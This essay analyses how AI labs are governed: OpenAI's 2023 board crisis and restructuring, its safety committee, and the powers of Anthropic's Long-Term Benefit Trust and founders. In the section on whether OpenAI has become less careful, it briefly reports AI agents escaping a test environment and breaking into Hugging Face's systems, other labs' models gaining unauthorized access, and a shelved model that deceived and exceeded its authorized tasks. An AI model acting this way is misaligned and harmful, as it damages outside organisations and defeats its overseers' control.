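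The Hershey trust and the Novo Nordisk Foundation get along with their companies because their aims are nearly the same. The Hershey trustees have a legal duty to keep money flowing to the school, and they would breach it by choosing directors who gave up profits for other causes. The Novo Nordisk Foundation must provide a stable basis for the company's business and support medical research, diabetes care and humanitarian work. Stability may require patience, but the other aims all require the company's money. Hershey's school benefits when the company sells more chocolate, whereas a lab that sells more of a dangerous model increases its revenue but harms its mission.

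Hershey and Novo Nordisk show that people whom investors can't remove can oversee a large business for a long time and protect it from takeovers and impatient shareholders. That protection might help a lab that wants to delay a release. But neither company asks its overseers to refuse a profitable product for the public's sake. Fried and Reiter set aside Bosch, Mozilla and Patagonia, which also answer to bodies with a mission, because those companies have no outside investors to defy.

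OpenAI has since moved somewhat closer to the Hershey model. Its Foundation owns 26% of the business, so the Foundation's directors have more to give away when the company earns more. This gives them a reason to avoid another fight with investors and to approve a profitable release.

### Was the design at fault?

Fried and Reiter conclude that guardians "can be worse than useless" and predict that few companies will again appoint guardians whom investors can't dismiss. The prediction seems sound, as Gioino notes that Sutskever and Murati both founded labs after leaving OpenAI and neither gave guardians control. The broader conclusion about guardians is less certain.

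The evidence comes from two companies, Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI, as Fried and Reiter acknowledge. Fried has also served as an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected with one of the disputes in the paper, though he doesn't name it. Both boards failed, but they had served for about 25 years between them before their crises, 21 at Ben & Jerry's and four at OpenAI, so the rate was roughly one crisis every twelve years. Two events are too few to support a forecast, but the longer record matters because outsiders hear about public fights, such as the one with Unilever, and seldom about mission-bound directors' quieter work, such as keeping a factory open.

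The two boards also failed for different reasons. Fried and Reiter doubt that the boycott was part of Ben & Jerry's historical social mission, which covered issues such as sustainable farming and opposing growth hormones in milk. On that view the directors went beyond their job, and Unilever could defeat them because it held the remaining legal powers. OpenAI's directors were arguably doing the central part of their job, which was choosing whom to trust with the company. No investor had the legal power to stop them, but they lost because Microsoft could hire their staff.

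This makes OpenAI an odd example of guardians doing too much. The directors acted boldly on Friday but gave way by Wednesday under pressure from investors, managers and employees, which roughly fits the older criticism. More legal protection would not have saved them, because they already had about as much as was legally possible.

Fried and Reiter's claim that the board achieved the opposite of its aims is plausible but hard to prove. The directors wanted a chief executive they could trust, but Altman returned with a board more to his liking. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as the old ones. Sutskever and Murati, whom Fried and Reiter count among the company's most safety-minded researchers, both left in 2024. But Sutskever said he left because he had "a big new vision" that suited a new company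 better, so he might have left anyway. The directors put investors' money at risk but did not wipe it out. OpenAI was worth $852 billion at the time of the trial, according to *Musk v. Altman live updates* (Wang, 2026).

Many of the board's problems look like bad execution. Sutskever called the process "rushed" and blamed the directors' inexperience "in board matters". He had named people in his memo whom the board might interview, but he recalled no discussion among the directors of interviewing them. He had expected employees not to "feel strongly either way". Nadella, who couldn't get a clear explanation from the directors, called the episode "amateur city". A better-prepared board might have hired outside investigators first, made sure Murati would publicly support the decision, and had evidence ready for the staff on the first day.

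But some of these mistakes came from the board's design. When directors choose each other, nobody else checks whether they have the experience to handle a crisis. Departures had left so few directors that four people could remove the chief executive, and they had to rely on his subordinates for information. They also believed he would stop them if he found out, which made an open investigation difficult. Even with a better plan, Microsoft could still have hired the staff. OpenAI also still needed outsiders' money, as both McCauley and Murati apparently accepted. According to The American Bazaar (2026), OpenAI used their testimony to show that its leaders had thought massive investment was necessary. Better execution would have improved the board's chances, but the board could still have ended up controlling a company without most of its researchers.

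Fried and Reiter doubt that either crisis would have happened under directors who answered to investors. That is probably right, but such directors might also have tolerated a chief executive they distrusted as long as the business grew. Fried and Reiter add that the guardians' real motives don't matter, because the damage followed either way. That is reasonable advice for someone deciding whether to buy shares, but motives matter more to someone asking whether guardians can make a lab careful, because neither board was deciding whether to hold back a dangerous and profitable product. Employees and investors might react differently to that decision if the guardians could show them alarming test results. Fried and Reiter think Anthropic's shareholders, for example, would be unlikely to end the Trust if humanity were really in danger. In 2023, OpenAI's directors asked their staff to accept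 an enormous loss without publicly offering any such evidence.

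## How far has OpenAI moved toward commercial priorities?

OpenAI's directors lost a dispute with investors and staff in 2023, but the company had begun moving toward commercial priorities years earlier and has moved further since. At first it relied on donations and had no products to sell. By the autumn of 2026, investors valued it at $1.25 trillion. Signed documents record most of the changes in who owns and controls it. It is harder to tell whether OpenAI has also become less careful with dangerous models, and the evidence is mixed.

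### How amoral drift works

Amoral drift, the loss of a company's social commitments under market pressure, can happen even if most of its owners have good intentions. In *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, Hart and Zingales (2017) imagine a company that can earn $100 without harming anyone, or earn $150 by causing $60 of pollution, which leaves society with a net gain of only $90.

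Most shareholders might vote for the clean way. They would give up $50 to prevent $60 of harm, so they would have to count each dollar of harm to others as more than about 83 cents of their own money. But a takeover bid can defeat even a majority of such shareholders. With invented prices, it works like this:

1. Investors expect the board to stay clean, so all the shares together are worth $100.
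2. A bidder who cares only about money offers $120. He adds that if he wins control, he will force out everyone who didn't sell at a price equivalent to $110.
3. Each small shareholder knows that one decision won't settle the outcome. If the bid fails, a shareholder who sold at the higher price can buy back in at the lower one. If it succeeds, selling brings more than holding out. Selling is better either way.
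4. The bidder takes over, switches to the dirty way and gains $30.

A board that sees this coming may switch first. There is no equal pressure in the other direction, because a buyer who wanted to clean up a dirty company would have to pay $150 for a company that would be worth only $100 after the cleanup.

Hart and Zingales think this danger has shrunk. American law now makes it hard for a bidder to offer holdouts a much worse price, and companies have defenses that in effect force the bidder to win a shareholder vote.

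OpenAI has never had public shareholders for a takeover bidder to exploit. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* instead attributes the pressure on the company to "superstakeholders", employees and suppliers whose stake in its future profits gives them both the power and the motive to push it toward profit. Salaried employees and ordinary suppliers mostly want a company to survive and pay its bills, but those who own shares that could multiply in value have a reason to prefer a riskier and more profitable plan. They can also do more than most shareholders to push the company toward that plan. Microsoft, for example, supplies OpenAI with servers, and Altman once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be practically paralyzed if Microsoft cut them off.

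A founder can try to prevent amoral drift by appointing a board of like-minded people who choose their own successors. Hart and Zingales observed that this works well in charitable foundations, but founders who try it in companies "rarely succeed". In 2019, OpenAI put a charity's board in charge of a business.

### The capped-profit company

OpenAI raised $137 million in cash donations in its early years, along with free and discounted computing. By 2019 it estimated that building AGI would take about $10 billion, more than 70 times as much. To close this gap, OpenAI (2019) announced a "capped-profit" company. Investors and employees could earn a return up to a fixed multiple of what they put in, and anything beyond that would belong to the nonprofit.

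OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their money. Someone who invested $10 million could receive at most $1 billion, however valuable OpenAI became. OpenAI expected later caps to be lower and negotiated them with each investor. Altman said in 2021 that the cap was "single digits now", according to a forum post, *Info on OpenAI's “profit cap”*. OpenAI never published the full terms, so outsiders can't tell how tightly the caps would have limited investors.

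The 2019 structure had other protections. Investors and employees signed agreements accepting that OpenAI's Charter came first, even if that meant losing their whole stake. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake in the company, and those who did could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. OpenAI also said it was working "exclusively on developing new AI technologies, not commercial products". It hoped to wait until it had created safe AGI before working out how to earn a return.

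The company abandoned that last intention within about a year. OpenAI (2024) explained that by 2020 it had to show its technology could bring in revenue before it could raise more capital, so it built its first product. Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and become its preferred partner for selling the technology. Greg Brockman, then chief technology officer, told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI could refuse to license anything if licensing it went against the mission. OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, and Microsoft committed another $10 billion early in 2023.

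OpenAI became more commercial without a takeover, through a series of decisions that were each defensible given the one before. Larger models took more money, investors wanted revenue, revenue required products and customers, and serving those customers took more computers. The nonprofit kept its legal power over the company throughout, but when its directors used that power to fire Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, pressure from employees and investors led to his return within days.

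### The plan to end nonprofit control

In late 2024 investors put $6.6 billion into OpenAI. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, reports that the money would turn into debt unless the company adopted a more conventional for-profit structure, without caps on profits. OpenAI was losing money and could hardly ignore the threat of owing $6.6 billion, so the condition gave investors considerable influence over a decision that legally belonged to the nonprofit.

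That December, OpenAI proposed a public benefit corporation that would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would own shares and hire staff to pursue charitable work in areas such as health care, education and science. OpenAI complained that its existing structure did not let the board "directly consider the interests of those who would finance the mission", a restriction the founders had intended.

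The plan met opposition from former employees, advocacy groups and, most importantly, the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states. In February 2025, a group led by Musk offered $97.4 billion for control of OpenAI, which Altman rejected. In May, OpenAI (2025) announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all, and credited the decision to its talks with both attorneys general. It completed the restructuring on October 28, 2025.

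Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by a campaign that had opposed the original plan, compares the structure at each stage. The main differences are these:

| | 2019 structure | December 2024 plan | October 2025 outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the mission outrank profit? | Yes | No | Only in safety and security decisions |
| Nonprofit's power over the business | Manages it | A minority shareholder's | Appoints directors and can halt releases |
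| Limit on investors' profits | Yes | No | No |
| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2%, plus all profits above the caps | Reportedly about $30 billion | 26%, or about $130 billion, plus a warrant |
| Special authority over AGI | Yes | None mentioned | No |

When the restructuring closed, the OpenAI Foundation owned 26% of the business, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors the remaining 47%, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The Foundation's share has probably fallen since. Not For Private Gain (2026) calculates that it would be about 22% if OpenAI issued new shares for all of the $122 billion it raised in March 2026. That smaller share is worth more than the original because the company's value has risen so much.

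Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's computing, but that OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Microsoft's rights previously excluded AGI, so OpenAI could have decided never to sell it. Not For Private Gain noted that this exclusion was gone and called the loss of the nonprofit's authority over AGI "poignant".

Losing the caps could matter even more if OpenAI becomes extremely successful. Suppose the caps had limited investors and employees to $1 trillion in total. If the company eventually paid out $10 trillion, the nonprofit would have received about $9 trillion under the old rules, but would receive $2.6 trillion with its 26% stake. If the company paid out only $500 billion, the nonprofit would have received about $10 billion from its old 2% share, but would now receive $130 billion. The new arrangement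 is better for the nonprofit unless OpenAI succeeds on the scale for which its founders designed the caps. These invented figures leave out the nonprofit's warrant, a right to extra shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. The warrant would narrow the gap in the first case, but OpenAI hasn't published enough of its terms to show by how much.

### OpenAI's argument for raising so much money

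OpenAI says it made these changes for the sake of the mission. Its founders believed that a safety-minded lab has to work at the frontier. Donations had paid for a small research group, but by 2024 rival companies were investing hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI says investors would back it at that scale only if they received ordinary shares. It argues that a lab that refused these terms would have fallen behind and other companies would have built AGI without it.

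Altman gave a second reason in a letter to employees in May 2025. He wrote that serving everyone who wanted to use OpenAI's systems already required hundreds of billions of dollars and might eventually take trillions, and he called this service one of the most direct ways of fulfilling the mission. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* (2025) that the charitable Foundation's stake would be worth more as the company succeeded, and that the Foundation would start with a $25 billion commitment to health and to making society more resilient to AI.

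The first reason is strong if OpenAI has to be one of the companies that build AGI. But its mission is to ensure that AGI benefits humanity, and its Charter accepts that another careful project might get there first. The second reason makes it hard to tell commercial priorities from the mission. If selling more AI is itself a public benefit, nearly any investment in growth counts as serving the mission, and nothing forces directors to notice when the two diverge. The estimates have also kept rising, from $10 billion to possibly trillions, so it is unclear when the company would have enough money to stop worrying about investors.

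OpenAI's explanation for dropping the caps is less convincing. Altman wrote that they made sense when one lab seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not "in a world of many great AGI companies". But if competition keeps profits modest, investors would rarely reach a generous cap and would have had little reason to object to it. Their insistence on removing the caps suggests they thought very large profits were still possible, or at least that they disliked unusual terms enough to demand a change.

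### What the attorneys general obtained

The attorneys general had the power to object because OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware charity with its headquarters in California. In Delaware the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies OpenAI's as "all of humanity". Both states agreed not to oppose the restructuring in exchange for a list of commitments. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) includes these:

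- On safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests or anything else.
- The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require precautions, up to halting a release, even if a model is within the company's own risk limits.
- The committee's chair sits only on the Foundation's board, but may attend all the company's board meetings and see the safety information its directors receive.
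- Only the Foundation can appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them.
- Within a year, a second Foundation director will stop serving on the company's board. The company will also publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least annually.

The first commitment is much stricter than ordinary PBC law, which requires directors to balance the public's interests with shareholders'. Other PBC boards may put safety ahead of shareholders' interests, but OpenAI's board is now legally required to. An OpenAI director who votes to release a risky model because the company needs the revenue would be breaking a rule in the company's charter.

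However, considering only the mission doesn't always lead to caution. A director who believes that a model will cure diseases can vote to release it early for the sake of the mission. The agreements also leave open which decisions count as safety and security issues. For example, Not For Private Gain criticized the rule for not clearly covering lobbying, where a company's commercial interests can also conflict with the public's. The committee's exact powers depend on a September 2024 board resolution and a contract between the Foundation and the company, and OpenAI has published neither.

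Investors also have some power over the board. Shareholders can remove up to a third of the company's directors in any twelve-month period by a two-thirds vote. If every share carries one vote, the Foundation's 26% could not block a removal by itself, but the other owners would need Microsoft's shares to reach two-thirds. Investors could therefore remove a director for being too cautious, but the Foundation would choose the replacement.

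OpenAI's postponed stock market listing would give it scattered shareholders, as in Hart and Zingales's example, but a bidder who bought all their shares still could not appoint the board as long as the Foundation kept its special class of shares. The Foundation's directors are free to give those shares up, though they would have to warn California's attorney general 21 days before agreeing to a change of control, which would leave time for a lawsuit. The directors might face that choice if investors offered badly needed money on condition that OpenAI change its structure, as they did in 2024.

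The attorneys general matter more because few others can enforce a charity's purpose. Delaware doesn't let donors sue over a breach of duty by a charity's directors. Musk, a donor and co-founder, sued in federal court in California and lost, but OpenAI's commitments to the two states remained in force.

### Does the missing word "safely" matter?

Gioino also compared the mission statements in OpenAI's yearly tax filings and counted six changes in nine filings. In the earliest, the mission included helping the world build "safe AI technology" and openly sharing OpenAI's plans. OpenAI had dropped the promise to share by the 2020 filing. In 2022 and 2023, the stated mission was to build AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In the 2024 filing, which OpenAI released in November 2025, the stated mission is only to ensure that AGI "benefits all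 of humanity".

Alnoor Ebrahim, the Tufts University professor who first noticed the change, thinks it signals that profits now come before safety. He argues that it will be hard to hold either board accountable for safety if safety is in neither organization's mission.

The mission statement in OpenAI's tax filing is less worrying than its timing suggests. OpenAI had used nearly the same sentence since at least March 2019, when it added that it would pursue the mission "primarily by attempting to build safe AGI". The filing used the first half of that statement and left out the half that mentioned safety. A summary on a tax form also has less legal force than the purpose in a charity's founding certificate, and the attorneys general required OpenAI to keep that purpose. The Delaware Department of Justice described the mission as including the "safe development and distribution" of AGI, so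 at least one of the officials who can enforce the mission still interprets it as including safety.

The rule that directors may consider only the mission when they decide on safety matters more than the loss of the word "safely" from the mission statement. But Ebrahim's concern applies to that rule too, because the mission statement now mentions benefits and not danger. The deletion of "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" is better evidence of OpenAI's priorities. By 2024 the company was openly restructuring itself around what investors needed, so the phrase was no longer true.

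### The first year under the new rules

In September 2026, Not For Private Gain reviewed how well OpenAI had kept its commitments. The reviewers, from two advocacy groups, are critics of the company and worked from public evidence. They rated five of the 20 commitments they examined as kept and eight as presumably kept, meaning they saw no sign of a violation. They rated three as potentially broken, one as partly kept and one as uncertain, and the deadlines for the other two had not passed. Outsiders could confirm only a quarter of the commitments, which is a weakness in a system meant to reassure the public.

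The best evidence that the safety committee has real power comes from sworn testimony at the Musk trial. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, said that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed. He said that its requests for more information had held up other models, and that he had met no resistance when the committee used its authority. This weakens the criticism by Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen, who told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. The 2023 board tried to and failed, but Kolter's committee has apparently succeeded on a smaller scale. However, the public doesn't know which models the committee delayed, for how long, or what the delays cost, and a company can accept a week's delay more easily than it can give up a product.

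The committee's independence is more doubtful. By September 2026, nine of the Foundation's ten directors also served on the company's board, so the directors were almost all supervising themselves. OpenAI had until late October to move a second director off the company's board. By the reviewers' count, six of the ten had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market, including several who ran companies that were OpenAI customers. The reviewers found no evidence of staff dedicated to overseeing the company, and the Foundation still had no chief executive. Part-time directors without staff have to rely on the company's managers for information, which was also a problem for the 2023 board.

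At the trial, Taylor described the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about safety research, so he may not have meant to deny that the nonprofit supervises the company. Still, his answer is closer to the abandoned plan of December 2024 than to the agreements that replaced it.

The Foundation's financial interest gives it another reason to be lenient. *Not For Private Gain* had warned that the warrant might encourage the nonprofit to favor speed, because it pays out only if the share price rises more than tenfold within a set period. A delay of a few months would rarely determine whether the warrant pays out, but a long pause could.

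### Has OpenAI become less careful?

None of these structural changes proves that OpenAI tests its models less thoroughly or releases them with more known dangers. We need evidence of how it tested and released particular models to judge that.

Some of the evidence comes from OpenAI's written rules. Its Preparedness Framework sets out how it decides whether a model is safe enough to release. In May 2026 the company published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. The second document is weaker in several ways. It leaves out the promise to stop further development when a model reaches a critical level of danger, makes outside testing optional, and applies mostly to models that OpenAI releases, while the first also covers models used inside the company. Not For Private Gain considers this a retreat. OpenAI has not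 withdrawn the stricter promises, since the Preparedness Framework is still in effect, but they are missing from the framework that California can fine it for breaking.

OpenAI had also not updated the stricter document, its framework, since April 2025, despite promising to review it at least once a year. The framework contained no specific safeguards for models at the critical level, because OpenAI planned to write them before any model got there. In August 2026 the company decided that its Astra models might have reached that level in cyberattack ability. It paused a significant part of their training and testing until it could move the work to more secure systems, then restarted its largest training run on August 28. OpenAI did slow down when its rules called for it, but it had to devise the safeguards during the emergency that those rules were supposed to prepare it for.

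The most serious evidence against OpenAI is a July 2026 incident in which its AI agents got out of a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The reviewers believe that OpenAI could have foreseen and prevented it, and this was their main reason for doubting that the company puts the mission first in safety decisions. On November 16 California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI*, 2026). No court has ruled on the allegations, and proving that the safeguards were inadequate would not by itself show that commercial pressure was the reason. Anthropic and Meta also found that their models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during tests, though the reviewers judged OpenAI's case the most serious.

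OpenAI made its clearest choice in favor of caution two months after the break-in, when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a new flagship model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, its safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorized to do. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November, and said that month in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

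The decision not to release the model might have cost OpenAI somewhat less than $1 billion in revenue, assuming a delay of about a month and the earlier estimate of about $2.5 billion for a three-month delay. The company was losing more than $10 billion a quarter and trying to raise money that autumn, so it had strong reasons to want an impressive launch. If commercial pressure had completely overcome its caution, it would have released the model.

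But OpenAI also had commercial reasons to wait. Business customers don't want an agent that deceives them or exceeds its instructions, and another public failure so soon after the break-in could have frightened investors and strengthened the case for a lawsuit. Waiting until November to sell a better product also costs much less than never selling one. The episode is good evidence that OpenAI will accept a short delay when its own tests find a serious problem. It doesn't show whether the company would accept a loss it couldn't soon recover with better models.

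OpenAI's safety conduct is hard to compare over time, which weakens the case that it has declined. In 2019 the company had about 100 employees and no commercial products, so it could be careful without giving up much. Its models are now far more capable, its tests are more demanding, and its mistakes can harm many more people. More incidents could mean that the company has become less careful, or that the same level of care is no longer enough. Several of its safety leaders have left, but we can't tell from their departures alone which explanation is right.

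## How does Anthropic's trust work, and who can overrule it?

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust owns one share in the company, which pays it nothing, whereas OpenAI's Foundation owns a large part of the business it oversees and gets richer when that business grows. The Trust's power comes from its right to choose directors, which it has shared with Anthropic's seven founders since the company's listing in November 2026. The Trust alone fills three of the seven board seats, and the founders can normally decide who fills another three. The founders can probably block the Trust's choice for the remaining seat, and Anthropic's employees then resolve the dispute.

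### Five classes of shares

In its registration statement, Anthropic divided votes and claims on profits among five classes of stock:

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | The Trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders (one share) | 50.1% of general shareholder votes | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |
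| A | Public investors, founders and other shareholders | One per share, together 49.9% of general votes | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners | None, except where the law requires it | Yes |

The trustees vote the Class T share as a unit and can't sell it, according to Ortutay. The share doesn't expire, but it can't be used in general shareholder votes, which elect the other directors and decide on shareholders' proposals.

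The founders (Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah) dominate those general votes through Class F. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains that each founder also owns about 240 million Class A shares, and that together the seven own roughly 10% of the company. Without Class F, other shareholders could easily outvote them. Each founder has promised to give away 80% of their equity, and Class F lets them keep control after they do.

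A majority of the founders decides how to vote the Class F share. If they can't form a majority, its votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, which in effect leaves the decision to the other shareholders. The share disappears once the founders' company has had fewer than three of the seven founders in it for 90 days.

Class E gives employees a vote but no money, and its main known use is to settle disputes about one of the directors. Class A is the stock the public can buy, but Anthropic warned buyers that they generally won't affect the outcome of any vote "regardless of how they vote".

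Anthropic's largest business partners hold Class N stock, which is excluded from general votes. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), a reading of the final prospectus, puts Amazon's stake at 14.6% of the stock and Google's at 13.4%. Together they would receive more than a quarter of any profits Anthropic pays out, but they can't vote against a director who delays a product. If they sell their shares to an unrelated buyer, the shares generally turn into Class A and gain a vote, but all the Class A shares together have only 49.9% of the vote.

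### Who sits on the board?

The Trust elects three of the seven directors without needing anyone's agreement. General shareholders elect another three, and the founders' 50.1% is enough to decide those elections.

The Trust also nominates the "designated" director, whose vote could break a tie between the other six. Ortutay reports that the Trust can't appoint or remove this director without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control. But the committee's decision isn't final. If it refuses to approve the Trust's nominee, or to approve removing the designated director when there is no accusation of misconduct, it can put the question to a vote of employees, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese report based on one by TechCrunch.

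Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to handle nominations, but it exempts a "controlled company", in which one holder can choose most of the board. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story, explains that the Trust's board majority makes Anthropic such a company. Anthropic uses the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and one of its founders, on the committee. The Trust's power over the board is therefore the legal reason a founder can help block its choice of the designated director.

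In late October, Anthropic had six directors and one empty seat. Three of the six came from the Trust:

- Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix and Anthropic's lead independent director;
- Chris Liddell, a former chief financial officer of Microsoft and General Motors who also worked in Donald Trump's White House;
- Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drugmaker Novartis.

Liddell and Narasimhan make up the board's safety and risk committee. The other directors were Dario Amodei; Daniela Amodei, who chairs the board; and Yasmin Razavi, a partner at the venture capital firm Spark Capital. In September, Anthropic had said that general shareholders would elect the two Amodeis and a third person it had not yet named, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*.

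Jay Kreps, whom the Trust had elected, held the empty seat until he resigned in May. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by a writer using the name loops (2026), notes that the trustees had not replaced him by early October. The Trust has had the right to four seats since February, but Narasimhan joined only in April, a month before Kreps left, so the Trust's directors seem to have been an actual majority for only a few weeks.

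Four trustees choose these directors, and the Trust also has a vacancy. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who chairs the Trust, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and was previously a managing director of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank. The economist Ben Bernanke led the Federal Reserve, America's central bank, through the 2008 financial crisis. Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard physicist who belongs to JASON, a group of scientists that advises the government on national security.

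The trustees elect new trustees by majority vote, after notifying the nominating committee. Trustees serve one-year terms, with no limit on renewals. The membership has changed quickly. Bernanke joined in the summer of 2026 and Stubbs in October, so half of the trustees were only a few months into the job when Anthropic went public. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's supreme court whose appointment Anthropic (2026) announced that January, was no longer on the list of trustees in October.

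### If the Trust wanted to hold back a model

On the day of the listing, *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) asked who "actually gets to say no" when Anthropic's commercial interests conflict with its commitment to safety. Suppose Anthropic has finished a model with worrying but ambiguous test results. The trustees want three more months of tests, and all seven founders want to release the model now.

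The trustees can't order the delay. Anthropic told investors that the trustees have no authority over day-to-day management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). They can give advice and try to persuade the directors. Under the charter in force before the listing, Anthropic also had to warn the Trust before certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model. loops thinks the warning was meant to give the Trust's directors time to prevent such a step, but an ordinary product launch may not count as a transfer.

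The board can order the delay because it appoints and oversees the chief executive, and the directors of a public benefit corporation may lawfully give up revenue for safety. If the founders' three directors vote for the release, the delay needs the votes of all four directors whom the Trust elected or nominated. Those four don't have to vote as the trustees wish, because each has a duty to the company and must use their own judgment. If one of them finds the test results reassuring and votes for the release, it goes ahead by four votes to three.

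An empty seat weakens the Trust's position. With the board as it was in late October, a vote could have tied three to three. The charter at the time let the chief executive, Amodei, break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. If that rule still applies after the listing, the Trust can't stop a release he supports until it fills its fourth seat.

If the Trust lost the vote, it could try to replace a director who had voted for the release. That would be easy if the director held one of the three seats the Trust controls alone. The trustees could remove the director, elect someone who shared their concern, and ask the board to vote again. The threat of removal might itself change a vote.

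The Trust would find this much harder if the designated director had voted for the release. The nominating committee could refuse to let the trustees remove that director, and employees would then decide. The trustees could avoid this by alleging misconduct, but reading ambiguous test results differently is hardly misconduct. If the employees sided with the founders, the Trust could replace all three of its other directors and still lose by one vote. Stavros Gadinis, the Berkeley law professor, was referring to this limit when he told Ortutay that the trustees "may not be able to remove a majority".

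The founders can't use Class F to remove the Trust's directors, but they have other advantages. They run the company, so they learn the test results first and can explain them to the staff. They can also release the model during a dispute over the board, unless the directors have ordered them to wait. A release is hard to undo, and replacing a director takes time, particularly if employees have to vote.

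The founders and employees could also threaten to leave, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023. OpenAI's directors had more legal power than Anthropic's trustees have, but still gave way within five days. Anthropic's employees might not need to make that threat, because they have a formal vote on the designated director. But if they thought the trustees were right, they could use that vote to approve the removal over the committee's objection, and the founders would lose their majority for the release.

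### Can the founders abolish the Trust?

As a last resort, the founders could try to dissolve the Trust, which requires the approval of all seven founders and a majority vote among shareholders with voting rights, according to NPR. A single founder who sided with the trustees could therefore block this, even though a bare majority of founders is enough to control the Class F share. But the seven have worked together since they left OpenAI in 2020, and a unanimous decision would not be surprising if they thought the trustees were badly wrong.

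How much the shareholder vote matters depends on whether Class F shares count toward it, which NPR doesn't specify. If they do, seven founders who agree already have 50.1%, so the vote adds no protection. If only Class A shares count, the founders need other shareholders' votes. Employees' estimated $232 billion in equity is about 15% of a company worth roughly $1.5 trillion. If all of that equity were Class A shares and none belonged to the founders, founders and employees together would have roughly 40% of the Class A votes. They would need about a sixth of the remaining votes, which might not be hard to get from investors who wanted the model on sale.

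Mowshowitz concluded from the registration statement that the founders can overrule the Trust "with the employees". Roberto Tallarita, the Harvard law professor, also described an alliance between the founders and employees. Both descriptions suggest that the founders can't dissolve the Trust alone. Employees could help through their ordinary shares, a special vote, or both.

Dissolving the Trust would also be public. A listed company has to tell its shareholders what they are voting on, and organizing the vote usually takes weeks. Customers, regulators and journalists would learn that Anthropic's founders wanted to abolish the company's main safeguard in the middle of a dispute about safety. This might deter the founders more than the voting rules do. Gadinis thinks the pressure on public companies to be open could be as powerful as the other parts of Anthropic's structure.

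If the Trust were gone, its seats would presumably go to general shareholders, which would let the founders choose the whole board. The directors would still have to balance profit with the public benefit, but hardly anyone could enforce that duty.

### What changed with the listing

Anthropic designed the Trust to be only partly independent of shareholders. The outside lawyers who helped design it wrote in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) that its trustees would gain the power to elect a majority of the board "over time". Anthropic let a large enough majority of shareholders change the arrangement without the trustees' consent, but did not publish the full terms.

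Outsiders could only piece together how large that majority had to be. Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2026), a reference page checked by an AI model, lists two routes that applied until November 2025. One required 75% of the eligible votes, and the other involved majorities of the founders' and preferred investors' stock. (Venture capital investors usually buy preferred stock in private companies.) This page is a weak source, but no official account was available.

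In early October 2026, loops reported that it found no override of the Trust in Anthropic's charter, which had been amended a few weeks earlier. The charter let shareholders convert the Trust's share into ordinary stock only if the Trust consented. loops inferred that any way to dissolve the Trust without its consent must be in the trust agreement, which was private. On October 22, The Wall Street Journal still described the Trust's rules as undisclosed, and Anthropic's executives had already begun courting public investors, according to Bilanz's German translation, *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026). Anthropic filed its registration statement four days later.

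By then it had also asked its existing shareholders to approve the founders' new voting power, as The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported. The listing changed each group's position:

| | Before the listing | After the listing |
|---|---|---|
| Founders | Small stakes; common shareholders elected the two Amodeis | 50.1% of general votes, enough to fill three seats; each can veto the Trust's dissolution |
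| Investors | Preferred investors elected one director; a large enough majority of shareholders could change the Trust | No reserved seat; can't dissolve the Trust unless every founder agrees |
| The Trust | Elected four directors | Elects three directors alone and nominates a fourth; safer from investors, less so from founders |
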